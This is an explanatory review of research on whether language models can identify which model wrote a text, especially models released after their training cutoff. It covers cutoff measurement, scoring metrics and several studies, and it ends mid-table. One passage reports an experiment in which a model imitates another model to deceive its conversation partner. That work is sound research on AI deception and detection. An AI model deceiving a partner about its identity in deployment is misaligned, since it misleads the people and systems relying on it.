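# Whether language models can recognise models newer than their training data, and what web search changes

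## What it means for one language model to recognise another

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and is then trained further by its developer to answer questions and carry out tasks. Companies now have these models work with one another. One model writes code and another reviews it, or an agent (a model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser) bargains with someone else's agent. A model may do better, or do more harm, if it can tell what kind of partner it has. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) named this capacity interlocutor awareness in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, which defines it as a model's ability to infer its partner's identity and traits and adapt to them. They call the model that guesses who wrote a text the identifier, and the model that wrote it the target.

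A model's training text stops at some date while new models keep coming out, so a target may be newer than anything the identifier has read.

### Where knowledge of other models comes from

A language model gets most of its information from its main training run, on web pages, books, code and papers. That text includes news stories, technical reports, documentation and forum complaints about other models. A model can learn from these that Anthropic makes Claude, or that people found a particular release good at mathematics.

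Some of the training text is also by other models. People paste chatbot answers into web pages, which end up in the next round of training data, usually without a label identifying the model. Choi and colleagues suspect that this is why identifiers spot GPT, OpenAI's family of models, more easily than most others, since GPT models came early and their output is widespread. They could not check this because they did not have the training data.

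Articles about a model appear on the day of its release, but text written by the model builds up on the web only as people use it. If a model is released a month before another model's training data ends, that data may therefore contain plenty of description of the first model but very little of its writing.

After the main training, developers teach the model its name, who made it, how to speak and which questions to decline. This is nearly the only way a model can learn about itself, because when its training data ends, the web contains little or nothing about it and nothing it has written.

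### Stated cutoffs and effective cutoffs

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date, as stated by its developer, after which its training data holds little or nothing. Anthropic distinguishes the training data cutoff from a "reliable knowledge" cutoff, the same or earlier, up to which the model's knowledge is dependable. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a training data cutoff of July 2025, but the reliable knowledge cutoff is February 2025. Training data on the last months before a cutoff is thin, partly because people are still writing about those months after the data is collected.

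The effective cutoff is the date up to which a model shows knowledge when somebody tests it. The idea comes from Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, who collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well various models predicted each version. The measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), to which the model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N in turn,

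perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ).

A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. If a model's training data contained the article on Liverpool mostly as it stood in March 2020, the March 2020 version should have the lowest perplexity. Cheng and colleagues averaged perplexity over articles, rescaled each model's curve to run from 0 to 1, and looked for the lowest point. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reuses the method and takes the month with the lowest relative perplexity as the effective cutoff.

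For three model families trained on the Pile, an open collection of text, the low point fell in March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. FalconRW's training data ran to February 2023, but its low point for Wikipedia text was around January 2020. Cheng and colleagues searched the training sets and found two causes for the gap. New releases of Common Crawl, the web archive that most developers use, contain a good deal of old text. The tools that remove duplicates also miss near-copies, so old versions of an article accumulate and outweigh the recent one.

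Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which the makers of closed models seldom give. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models questions instead. They had a DeepSeek model draw about 8,400 candidate questions from news reports, checked these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week from 2021 to 2025. The questions concern events that nobody could have known in advance, such as the date of an actor's death. The same DeepSeek model graded every answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. The researchers then used an algorithm to find dates at which the average score dropped abruptly, and also asked each model for its own cutoff.

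| Model | Stated by developer | Reported by the model | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

Models' own reports are the worst guide to their training cutoffs. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, reported September 2021, which is two years off its measured cutoff and nearly three off its officially stated one. Pęzik and colleagues attribute this to cautious training or poor self-assessment. But September 2021 was also the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, whose answers are all over the web, and OpenChat 3.5, from a different developer, reports the same month. Both models may be repeating a sentence they read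 many times in training. This is a guess, but if it is right, text written by one model has shaped what other models believe about themselves.

When a model shows two drops, the last is the safer one to read as a cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model such as Claude Sonnet 4 went through separate phases of training, the first of which ended in early 2023. But they also found a drop in the same two weeks of February 2023 for eleven models from nine developers, and nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a training phase at the same time. A change in the questions, or in the web data that all the models share, seems a likelier cause of that drop.

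Measured cutoffs can also fall after stated ones. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 financial questions for each month and identified the first month in which accuracy had fallen to its later, lower level. GPT-5.6 Sol, with a stated cutoff of February 16, 2026, did not reach that level until June. GPT-6 Astra, with a stated cutoff of April 30, also reached it in June. About a month of each gap comes from the definition, since the measured date is the first month the model doesn't know about, while the stated cutoff is the end of its training data. The rest of the gap suggests that OpenAI's dates are conservative. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) found errors in the other direction, with measured cutoffs up to eight months before the developers' dates among 15 models.

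A model also doesn't have a single effective cutoff. Cheng and colleagues defined effective cutoffs separately for each source and topic, and later results support this. Llama 3.3 70B can answer questions about news up to September 2023. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that its accuracy on dated American economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions falls to chance after mid-2021. None of these tests was designed to measure what a model knows about other AI models, so the effective cutoff for that topic could be earlier or later than any date above. A study that uses stated cutoffs to decide which target models are newer than the training data will misclassify some of them.

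Some developers publish no overall cutoff date, so *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the estimate from Jia's audit for Alibaba's Qwen3.6.

### The months between cutoff and release

Developers need time to train, test and prepare a model after they stop collecting text. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a stated cutoff of September 2024, so at release it had little or nothing in its training data about DeepSeek R1 (January 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) or even OpenAI's own o4-mini (April 2025). A target is in-range if it was released before the identifier's knowledge cutoff and out-of-range if it was released after, so all three are out-of-range for GPT-5.

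The delay between a model's cutoff and its release has shortened, at least among models whose dates are public. OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* lists an April 2026 cutoff for that model, and Li and colleagues record its release in September. The dates for Anthropic's larger models come from two similar Anthropic pages, *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Delay in calendar months |
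|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2024 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | August 2025 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable) | October 2025 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 2026 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | July 2026 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | September 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | September 2026 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 3 |
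| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | 4 |

Models are now released so often that a shorter delay between training cutoff and release does not mean fewer models are missing from the training data. By October 17, 2026, ten days after Claude Haiku 5.5 came out, at least six other models had appeared since its June cutoff: GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and an update of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

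The gap also widens the longer a model stays in service. Anthropic lists a June 2026 cutoff for all four models in its current range, including Claude Fable 5.2, so every model released since then is newer than the training data of all four. The older Claude Fable 5 will remain available until at least June 2027, when its knowledge will be 17 months old.

### Attributing, knowing and predicting

Suppose an agent running on GPT-6 Astra receives a message in early November 2026 from Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October. Saying that the agent "recognises" its partner could refer to at least three abilities.

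If the message carries no label, the agent can try to work out from the writing alone which model produced it. This task, called attribution, depends on fingerprints, the regularities that distinguish one model's output from that of others. The agent must have seen such regularities before and connected them with a name.

If the message is signed "Claude Haiku 5.5", the agent doesn't need to work out which model wrote it, but it still needs to know who makes Claude Haiku 5.5, how large it is and what it does well. GPT-6 Astra, with a cutoff in April, should have read nothing about it. If it knows earlier Claude models, it can infer from the name that this is one of Anthropic's small models and is later than version 4.5. But it would infer the same things about a model that did not exist. Retrieval, which means fetching outside text and placing it in the model's context before it answers,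 can replace such guesses with facts. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports 89–97% accuracy on same-day news with web search and 51–61% without.

The agent may also need to predict what its partner will do, for example whether Claude Haiku 5.5 will catch an error in a long calculation, refuse a certain request, or give way if the agent insists. Knowing the partner's name helps only as far as the agent knows how that model behaves. Even without a name, the agent may learn a good deal about its partner's arithmetic from ten exchanges. An agent shows identity-aware behaviour when it changes its own conduct because of what it believes about who its partner is, whether or not that belief is true.

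A system can have one of these abilities without the other. A program that only sorts texts by author could attribute the message correctly without containing any information about Anthropic, while an agent that has read the full documentation of Claude Haiku 5.5 might fail to identify a paragraph that model wrote.

### Family, line, version and size

An answer can also be right at one level of identity and wrong at another. The broadest level is the model family, the models that one developer releases under a common name, such as GPT, Claude or Llama. A family can be divided into lines. Anthropic's documentation assigns each Claude model to a line, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 share one. The narrowest level is the exact version. Size, usually a count of the model's adjustable parameters, is separate from these levels, so models in different families can be the same size.

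For newer models, the level of identification makes a large difference. Claude Haiku 5.5 is out-of-range for GPT-6 Astra, but the Claude family is years old, so "Claude" is a reasonable guess if the new model still writes somewhat like its predecessors. GPT-6 Astra would have no such basis for identifying a model from a company founded last spring. Choi and colleagues ask only for the family in their main test and provide a fixed list of five, so their out-of-range targets are always new members of families that the identifier can choose by name.

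Choi and colleagues also ran a small test of the finer levels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read code from four models, all in-range by their account, and had to name the family, the exact model and one of four size bands. It placed GPT-4o-mini in the right family 41% of the time and named it exactly 26% of the time. It placed Claude 3.5 Haiku, a member of its own family, in the right family 42% of the time but never named it exactly. It put Haiku in the right size band 75% of the time, but this figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic has not published Haiku's size, and the paper itself lists it as unknown.

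### How to score a guess

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It means little unless compared with the chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing. With five equally common families, the chance level is 20%. Choi and colleagues add a sixth option, "Cannot Identify", which lowers the chance level to about 17% for an identifier that picks among all six at random. An identifier that always chose "Cannot Identify" would score zero, so a score under 20% can come from abstentions as well as wrong guesses.

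Accuracy also conceals favourites. Take 100 texts, 20 from each of five families, and an identifier that answers "GPT" 50 times and is right in 16 of those cases. Two numbers describe how it does on GPT:

- Precision is the share of its "GPT" answers that are correct: 16/50 = 0.32.
- Recall is the share of the real GPT texts that it finds: 16/20 = 0.80.

F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 0.512/1.12, or about 0.46. It is always closer to the lower of precision and recall when they differ, so an identifier cannot get a high F1 by calling everything GPT. An identifier that answers "GPT" to all 100 texts has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.20, which still gives it a middling F1 of 0.33, even though it hasn't told any two texts apart. Its F1 for each of the other four families is zero, so a score for one family needs to be reported with the others.

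### The claim to test

Choi and colleagues think current models are unlikely to recognise a model released after their knowledge cutoff. They still expect interlocutor awareness to become more relevant, because models with online search can look up what a newer model is like and what it can do.

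## How well models identified others released after their cutoff

The claim that models are unlikely to recognise newer ones rests on one experiment. Choi and colleagues had each of nine models, from five families, guess which family produced texts by all nine, including itself, for a total of 81 pairs of identifier and target.

Choi and colleagues drew 100 items from each of six public datasets. The targets solved competition mathematics problems, completed Python functions, summarised news articles, replied to chat messages, answered questions about elections and judged moral situations. An identifier read all 600 answers from each target, one at a time. The prompt told it whether to concentrate on reasoning, style or values, and offered six options: GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and "Cannot Identify". For four of the six datasets, the prompt also told the identifier to ignore formatting,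 which may have deprived it of a useful clue.

Identifiers named the right family for 33.8% of texts by in-range targets and 14.9% of texts by out-of-range targets. Accuracy on newer targets was below chance, whether chance is 20% (five families) or 16.7% (six options). Choi and colleagues conclude that exposure to a model's output during training is a major factor in identifying it later. The two averages suggest this, but the results for individual pairs give it little support.

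### Which pairs were in-range

The paper lists a release date and training cutoff for each model. Few pairs are in range, and they involve only three or four targets.

| Identifier | Released | Cutoff | In-range targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct v0.3 | May 2024 | Unknown | None |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | October 2023 | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | December 2023 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | July 2024 | Mistral, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o-mini |
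| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | December 2023 | None |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | July 2024 | Mistral, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o-mini |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | October 2024 | Mistral, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o-mini, perhaps Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| DeepSeek V3 | March 2025 | July 2024 | Mistral, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o-mini |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | June 2024 | Mistral |

Mistral's cutoff is unknown, but all the other models were released after Mistral was, and therefore after its cutoff. Claude 3.5 Haiku was released in the same month as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cutoff, so it may have come out before or after that cutoff. Excluding that pair leaves 13 in-range pairs.

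Choi and colleagues also chart the accuracy of every pair on every dataset, so a reader can regroup the pairs. Averaging the charted values gives exactly 33.8% and 14.9% if the in-range group holds 22 pairs, made up of the 13 above and the nine in which a model judged its own text. But those nine pairs are out-of-range by the paper's own definition, because every model is released after its training data ends.

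The nine raise in-range accuracy considerably, because models gave the right family for 59% of their own texts. Without them, in-range accuracy drops to 16.1%, barely above the 14.9% for newer targets. Moving the nine to the out-of-range group, where their dates place them, raises that group's accuracy to 20.8%, so models then do better on newer targets than on in-range ones.

A better test of exposure excludes every pair from the same family, because a model may name its own family for reasons unrelated to the text.

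| Pairs compared | In-range | Out-of-range |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 33.8% | 14.9% |
| Without models judging their own text | 16.1% | 14.9% |
| Different families only | 16.1% | 7.2% |
| Different families, Claude and DeepSeek identifiers only | 17.3% | 17.6% |

The exposure effect seems to return in the third row because the two groups have a different mix of identifiers. A Claude or DeepSeek model is the identifier in 12 of the 13 in-range pairs. The out-of-range group contains all the guesses that GPT-4o-mini, the two Llama models and Mistral made about other families, and these four almost never got another family right. The gap disappears when the comparison includes only the four Claude and DeepSeek identifiers.

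Accuracy also depended on the target model. Those four identifiers recognised GPT-4o-mini's family 43.9% of the time and Llama 3.1's 2.4% of the time, although both targets were in-range for all four. The fairest comparison the data allow is therefore between two targets from the same family, one on each side of the cutoff. The four identifiers scored 35.3% on o4-mini, which is out-of-range, about nine points lower than on GPT-4o-mini. They scored 1.6% on Llama 3.3, also out-of-range, about a point lower than on Llama 3.1.

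The nine-point difference may be a real effect of exposure. Neither GPT model was released before the Llama and Mistral identifiers' cutoffs, and those identifiers did equally badly on both, at about 6%, so o4-mini doesn't seem to be harder to recognise in general. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku did better on o4-mini, the newer model. This version of GPT-4o-mini is also dated July 18, 2024, and three of the four identifiers have a July 2024 cutoff, so they can have read at most two weeks of text by or about it. I would not put much weight on a difference that depends on four identifiers and one target.

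### Whether models recognise their own family

The paper also finds that models are best at identifying their own family. The charts show that some identifiers are very accurate on their own family but do very badly on everything else.

| Identifier | Own family | Other families | All nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 1% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95% | 1% | 22% |
| o4-mini | 85% | 3% | 21% |
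| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 5% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 12% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64% | 11% | 23% |
| Mistral Instruct v0.3 | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13% | 22% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 11% | 25% | 22% |

Two of the nine target models are GPT models, so an identifier that answered "GPT" to every text would score 100% on those two, 0% on the others and 22% overall. GPT-4o-mini's results are nearly the same. Accuracy averaged over all 81 pairs of identifier and target is 20.0%. It would have been 21.0% if each of the nine identifiers had always named its own family.

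High accuracy on one's own family and low accuracy elsewhere could also come from a model that knows its own writing and chooses "Cannot Identify" for the rest. The F1 scores rule this out for GPT and Llama. Always answering "GPT" gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 2/9, or 0.22, so

F1 = 2 × 0.22 × 1 / (0.22 + 1) ≈ 0.36.

The paper's F1 for GPT models identifying GPT is 0.37 on mathematics and between 0.34 and 0.38 on all six datasets. A model that recognised its family and abstained otherwise would have scored close to 1. On news summaries, the two GPT identifiers found 97% of the GPT texts but had an F1 of only 0.36. That requires a precision of about 0.22, so they must also have answered "GPT" for nearly all the summaries by the other seven models. The Llama identifiers' scores on summaries imply that they likewise answered "Llama" for nearly every text. Only one of the nine target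 models is from Mistral, so always answering "Mistral" would give an F1 of 0.20, and the paper reports 0.16 to 0.21.

This reasoning depends on how Choi and colleagues averaged their scores. They report one F1 for each pair of families, averaged over the models in the family. The GPT and Llama figures fit pooling each identifier's answers on all nine targets before computing F1, but some of the Mistral figures don't. Mistral named the right family for 4–5% of GPT code, which limits its F1 to about 0.09, but the chart shows 0.31. Leaving out the "Cannot Identify" answers before computing F1 could explain the difference. If so, the paper's F1 and accuracy are based on different sets of answers, at least for an identifier that abstains often.

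Choi and colleagues tested four identifiers on code for bias towards particular answer letters by shuffling which letter stood for which family. The F1 scores hardly changed, which shows that the models were not simply choosing option (A). The test does not rule out a bias towards a name such as "GPT", because shuffling the letters does not change the names.

The models' most common answer also depended on the type of text. DeepSeek V3 recognised 95% of GPT's news summaries but only 2% of Claude's, whereas for texts about moral situations it recognised 3% of GPT's and 96% of Claude's. Claude 3.5 Haiku named its own family for every Claude text about a moral situation but for only 17% of Claude's chat replies. The paper attributes such differences to Claude's values being more recognisable than those of other families. The differences seem at least as likely to come from a habit of answering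 "Claude" whenever the subject is ethics.

Some results are better than a model could get by always giving the same answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reading code, named the right family for 85% of Claude texts, 63% of GPT texts and 33% of Mistral texts, and for 37% over all nine targets. The DeepSeek models identified GPT and Claude far more successfully than themselves, which contradicts the general claim about models' own families but shows that they weren't just repeating their maker's name.

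Choi and colleagues also found that models trained to reason at length before answering scored 2 to 6.5 F1 points higher on other model families, and they suggest later cutoffs as one possible reason. Later cutoffs can't explain why DeepSeek R1 had a higher F1 score than DeepSeek V3, since both have a July 2024 cutoff. V3 had higher accuracy than R1.

Claiming authorship too readily has misled other research on self-recognition. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, showed five commercial models single pieces of code and asked whether they had written them. One third of the pieces were the model's own, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 67% of the time. Raw accuracy ranged from 38% to 67%. They therefore used balanced accuracy,

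½ × (share of its own code that a model claims + share of others' code that it disclaims),

which is 50% for any constant answer. All 15 combinations of model and dataset came out between 49% and 58%.

In a second task, the models had to pick their own solution from a pair. GPT-5 did so 82% of the time against Grok 4 Fast, while DeepSeek V3 did so 29–31% of the time against every opponent. Across 14 pairings, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was the longer one. Most of the models were choosing the longer, better documented code, which made those with long solutions appear to recognise their own work and those with short ones appear to mistake another model's solution for their own.

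### Exact versions and longer conversations

A small test by Choi and colleagues of how well models identify a model's family and exact name gives further reason to doubt that exposure to a model in training is enough to recognise it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet placed Llama 3.1 in the right family only 3% of the time and never named it exactly, although Llama 3.1 came out three months before Sonnet's cutoff. Sonnet gave the exact name for 13% of Mistral's code.

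Sonnet's accuracy in identifying a model's family also depended on what else it was asked. In the main experiment, which used the same dataset, it recognised Claude 3.5 Haiku's family in 88% of cases and GPT-4o-mini's in 79%. When it also had to give a version and a size, its accuracy on the family fell to just over 40% for both models. A single percentage from either test is therefore a weaker measure of what Sonnet knows than it seems. Sonnet chose the right size band for 25% of Mistral's code and 15% of Llama's, while random guessing among the four bands would be right 25% of the time.

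An agent usually has more than one text to judge from. In a separate test, identifiers held casual conversations with a target for up to three turns, each consisting of a message and its reply. They could ask anything except who the target was. The options this time were GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and "Cannot Identify". Each identifier-target pair held 20 conversations.

Choi and colleagues scored this test with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k conversations drawn at random from the 20 ended in a correct guess. If c of n conversations did, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a,

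pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

An identifier that is right in 2 conversations out of 20 has a pass@1 of 0.10 and a pass@10 of 0.76. Varying the guesses raises pass@10, because a model that guesses differently each time is more likely to be right at least once. Random guessing among the seven options would give an expected pass@10 of 0.79, but the paper's pass@10 averages after three turns stay below 0.4. This may be because identifiers mostly gave the same answer in all 20 conversations, which would be right for only one family.

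According to the paper, longer conversations helped most identifiers but not GPT and Claude models, which may have reasoned too much about the later turns and abandoned correct first guesses. This is uncertain because the chart's curves represent identifiers according to the text but target families according to the caption.

Stronger models now seem to identify their partners better with more turns of conversation. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) had a model talk to an unknown partner and decide whether the partner was a copy of itself or a different model told to imitate it. Eight of the nine models tested came out between December 2025 and early March 2026. Developers usually release a model months after its training cutoff, so the training data of most of the nine can have included little or nothing written by the others.

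Gemini 3.1 Pro decided correctly 81% of the time across all its opponents, compared with 77% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 55% for GPT-5.4. Chance is 50%. When Gemini imitated Claude, Claude's success rate rose from 40% with one turn to 90% with three or more. When Claude imitated Gemini, Gemini's rose from 20% to between 70% and 80%. Ministral 8B, a weak model, did no better against Gemini with extra turns.

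This is easier than attribution because the model only has to notice that its partner is not itself, without identifying it, but harder because the partner is trying to deceive it. Mitropolsky and colleagues also let the imitator question a real copy of the target beforehand. In the trials that limited the number of questions, Gemini needed only one to imitate Claude successfully every time. A brief exchange can therefore sometimes make up for what an imitator never saw in training, but this experiment didn't test whether it can do the same for a model trying to recognise another.

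### New versions and new families

All the models Choi and colleagues used, both as identifiers and as targets, date from 2024 and 2025, and several were small even by the standards of the time. Researchers have since run related tests on 2026 models and got much stronger results for some tasks.

Recent models seem able to tell machine text from human text even without training on text from the model that wrote it. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models from three generations judge 1,000 human texts and 15,000 texts written by the same models. The average F1 score rose from 23% for detectors from 2023 and early 2024 to 93% for those from 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 99.2% across all 15 writing models, including seven other 2026 models whose text is very unlikely to have been in its training data. Text from newer models was somewhat harder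 to detect, and Claude Opus 4.7's was the hardest, but the detector's generation made more difference than the writing model's. Models had no consistent advantage in detecting their own text.

Barkhordar and Thapa told judges the names of two models and asked which of two solutions one of them had written. Some pairs included models released close to or after the judges, so a judge could know their code only from other models in the same family. The highest accuracy was 82%, on a pair where choosing the longer solution was correct 89% of the time. On two other pairs, every judge scored below chance. Those judges could tell the two styles apart but attached the wrong name to each, so a model can detect that a text comes from a different source without being able to identify that source.

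In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating Choi and colleagues' experiment on current models. They collected short stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs. The identifying models saw one text at a time, without web access or a list of candidates, and had to name the developer, family and version of the model that wrote it. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right lab for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

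Always guessing the same lab couldn't produce that figure, because the guess would be right for one lab and wrong for the other two. The figure combines older and newer models, so it doesn't measure accuracy on the newer ones alone. But only 2% of the texts were wrongly attributed. If models newer than Opus 5.5's training data wrote a tenth of the texts, Opus 5.5 named the right lab for at least 80% of that tenth. I think the claim that identifiers are unlikely to recognise new models is probably out of date for these three labs, at least when it comes to naming the lab.

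For the other eight labs, accuracy was at most 35%. The 98% is a recall, meaning the share of Anthropic's texts that Opus 5.5 correctly identified. Texts from the smaller labs are often credited to the large ones, so when Opus 5.5 answers "Anthropic", it is right less than 98% of the time.

Greater general ability probably accounts for much of the improvement since 2025. In a related test, Desai and colleagues asked 72 models whether a person or an AI had written a text and which of the two had come up with its ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both answers right 27% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 got both right 91% of the time. Across 61 of the models, accuracy correlated at 0.94 with a general capability index.

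The same study offers better evidence for an effect of exposure than Choi and colleagues' averages, though that evidence concerns human writers. Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of stories by writers it described as very familiar, but of none of the 91 stories by unknown authors. Fable 5.2 also recognised familiar writers in new work, naming the author of all 15 post-cutoff stories by writers with more than a million ratings on the book site Goodreads.

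An identifier may recognise a new version of a known model family because it was trained on a lot of text from earlier versions and can connect that text with the family's name. In Choi and colleagues' data, the Claude and DeepSeek identifiers identified o4-mini as a GPT model about a third of the time, though it was released about nine months after most of their training data ended. Some of those answers came from the identifiers' habit of answering "GPT", which is correct for any new GPT model.

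When text comes from a new model family, an identifier can at most decide that it matches none of the earlier ones. Choi and colleagues did not test this case. All their targets came from listed families, so "Cannot Identify" was never the best possible answer.

DeepSeek is the closest to a new family in their data, because both of its models came out after every identifier's known cutoff and the name was much less familiar before 2025. Identifiers from other families recognised its texts 1% of the time. They recognised Llama's only 1.5% of the time, even though Llama was older and better known and one of its models came out before several identifiers' cutoffs. So being old enough to appear in the training data doesn't make a family easy to name.

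Desai and colleagues found something similar among current models. Identifiers usually mistook text by Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, for Claude's, and text by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's.

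## Why models credit text to a few famous families

When models misidentify which model wrote a text, they mostly name GPT or Claude, even when all the possible authors are about equally new. A training cutoff can explain why a model fails to identify a newer one, but not which wrong name it gives. If the only problem were that it had never read the newer model's writing, its wrong answers would probably be spread across all the families it knows.

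### Ten models and two favourite names

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models write texts and then judge who had written them. Three were GPT models (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5). The others were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2, Qwen3 235B and GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, in response to 20 everyday prompts such as a request to explain why renewable energy is important. Every model then judged all the texts in two ways.

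One question was whether the model had written the text itself. The ten models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering no. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never answered yes, while GLM did so for nearly half the texts and Gemini for nearly all the long ones. No model's F1 reached 30%, and always answering yes would give 18%.

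The models also had to choose the author from a list of all ten. They were right 10–11% of the time, when random guessing would give 10%. GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts but were named in 94.0% of answers about short texts and 97.7% of answers about long ones, even though long texts contain more evidence about their author. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, while at least half of the models never named themselves.

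The ten models did about as well as they would have done without reading anything, however they had divided their answers among the names.

Training cutoffs explain part of this. All ten models, the oldest being a March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3, came out after the cutoffs of GPT-5 and Grok 4, which were asked to identify them. But this was true of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2, so newness cannot explain why nearly all the answers named GPT or Claude.

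### Knowing a name without knowing the style

Bai and colleagues tested whether the identifiers lacked information about the other families. They asked each model "Who are you?" and "What is [model name]?" ten times each, and GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the answer gave the right family. Nine of the ten models always named their own family correctly, while the tenth, GLM, called itself Claude half the time. When asked about other models, all ten consistently recognised Claude and DeepSeek, and most recognised Gemini, GPT and Qwen, but they did worst on GLM.

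This test was easy to pass by repeating part of the question, because the judge accepted "DeepSeek" as the family of a model with "deepseek" in its name. That makes the failures on GLM more striking, though some may have occurred because GLM also commonly stands for "generalized linear model", a statistical method. Unfamiliar names can't be the main reason for the bias, because every identifier recognised the name DeepSeek, yet it and five other families together received only the remaining 2.3% of answers on long texts.

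Bai and colleagues could read the reasoning of four of the models (GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and GLM). These models often ranked GPT, Claude and Gemini above other families and treated good prose as a sign of a top model. GLM wrote that one candidate was a Chinese model and might therefore have "certain stylistic patterns or limitations". It also interpreted the "flash" in Gemini 2.5 Flash to mean that the model prioritised speed over depth. A model that reasons this way will credit any well-written text to the family it rates highest, and by 2025 models from many companies could write well.

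GPT-5 ruled itself out as an option, writing that "OpenAI's gpt-5 isn't released yet, so that's not real." On the yes/no question, it wrote that claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea", so some of the "no" answers may come from caution learned in training. Bai and colleagues raise the possibility that developers deliberately trained commercial models not to recognise themselves.

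In another case, GPT-5 identified the construction "not merely X but Y" in a text as common in Claude's writing, but Gemini had written the text. When Bai and colleagues counted "not merely" in all the long texts, they found that Gemini used it most and Claude much less. GPT-5 had picked out a real stylistic marker but linked it to the wrong model, as Barkhordar and Thapa's judges did with code.

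A model's written reasoning doesn't always determine its answer, so these passages are weak evidence of why models favour famous families. The preference itself, however, is visible in their answers.

### Why examples help more than a list of candidates

Bai and colleagues also told the models that the text came from one of ten named models. Accuracy on the ten-way question stayed at around 10%, which is unsurprising because the ordinary prompt for that question already listed those ten names. The list was new information for the yes/no question, but only GPT-4.1's F1 improved, and it remained low.

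A list shows an identifier which answers are possible, but not how a model such as Kimi K2 writes. Labelled examples of each model's writing provide that information. A list may also do harm if the identifier reads meaning into words like "mini" and "flash".

Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, tested both. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each wrote analyses of political statements, in a system where several models assess the same claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read 900 of these, 225 from each model, and chose which of the four had written each one. It was right 70.4% of the time without being shown any examples. Chance is 25%, although the paper gives 20%, which would be correct only if there were a fifth option.

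With 40 labelled examples in its prompt, ten from each model, Sonnet 4.6 was right 99.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 often wrote "not verifiable as stated" in these analyses, and a few examples are enough to link a phrase like that to a name. Llama 3.3 70B gained much less, rising from between 20% and 24% without examples to 39% with them, so the benefit also depends on how well the identifier can use the examples.

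Even without examples, Sonnet 4.6 was much less biased than the 2025 models. Dietrich reports its recall and F1 for each family, which is enough to estimate how often it gave each name.

| Author | Texts written | Times named | Share of its texts found | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
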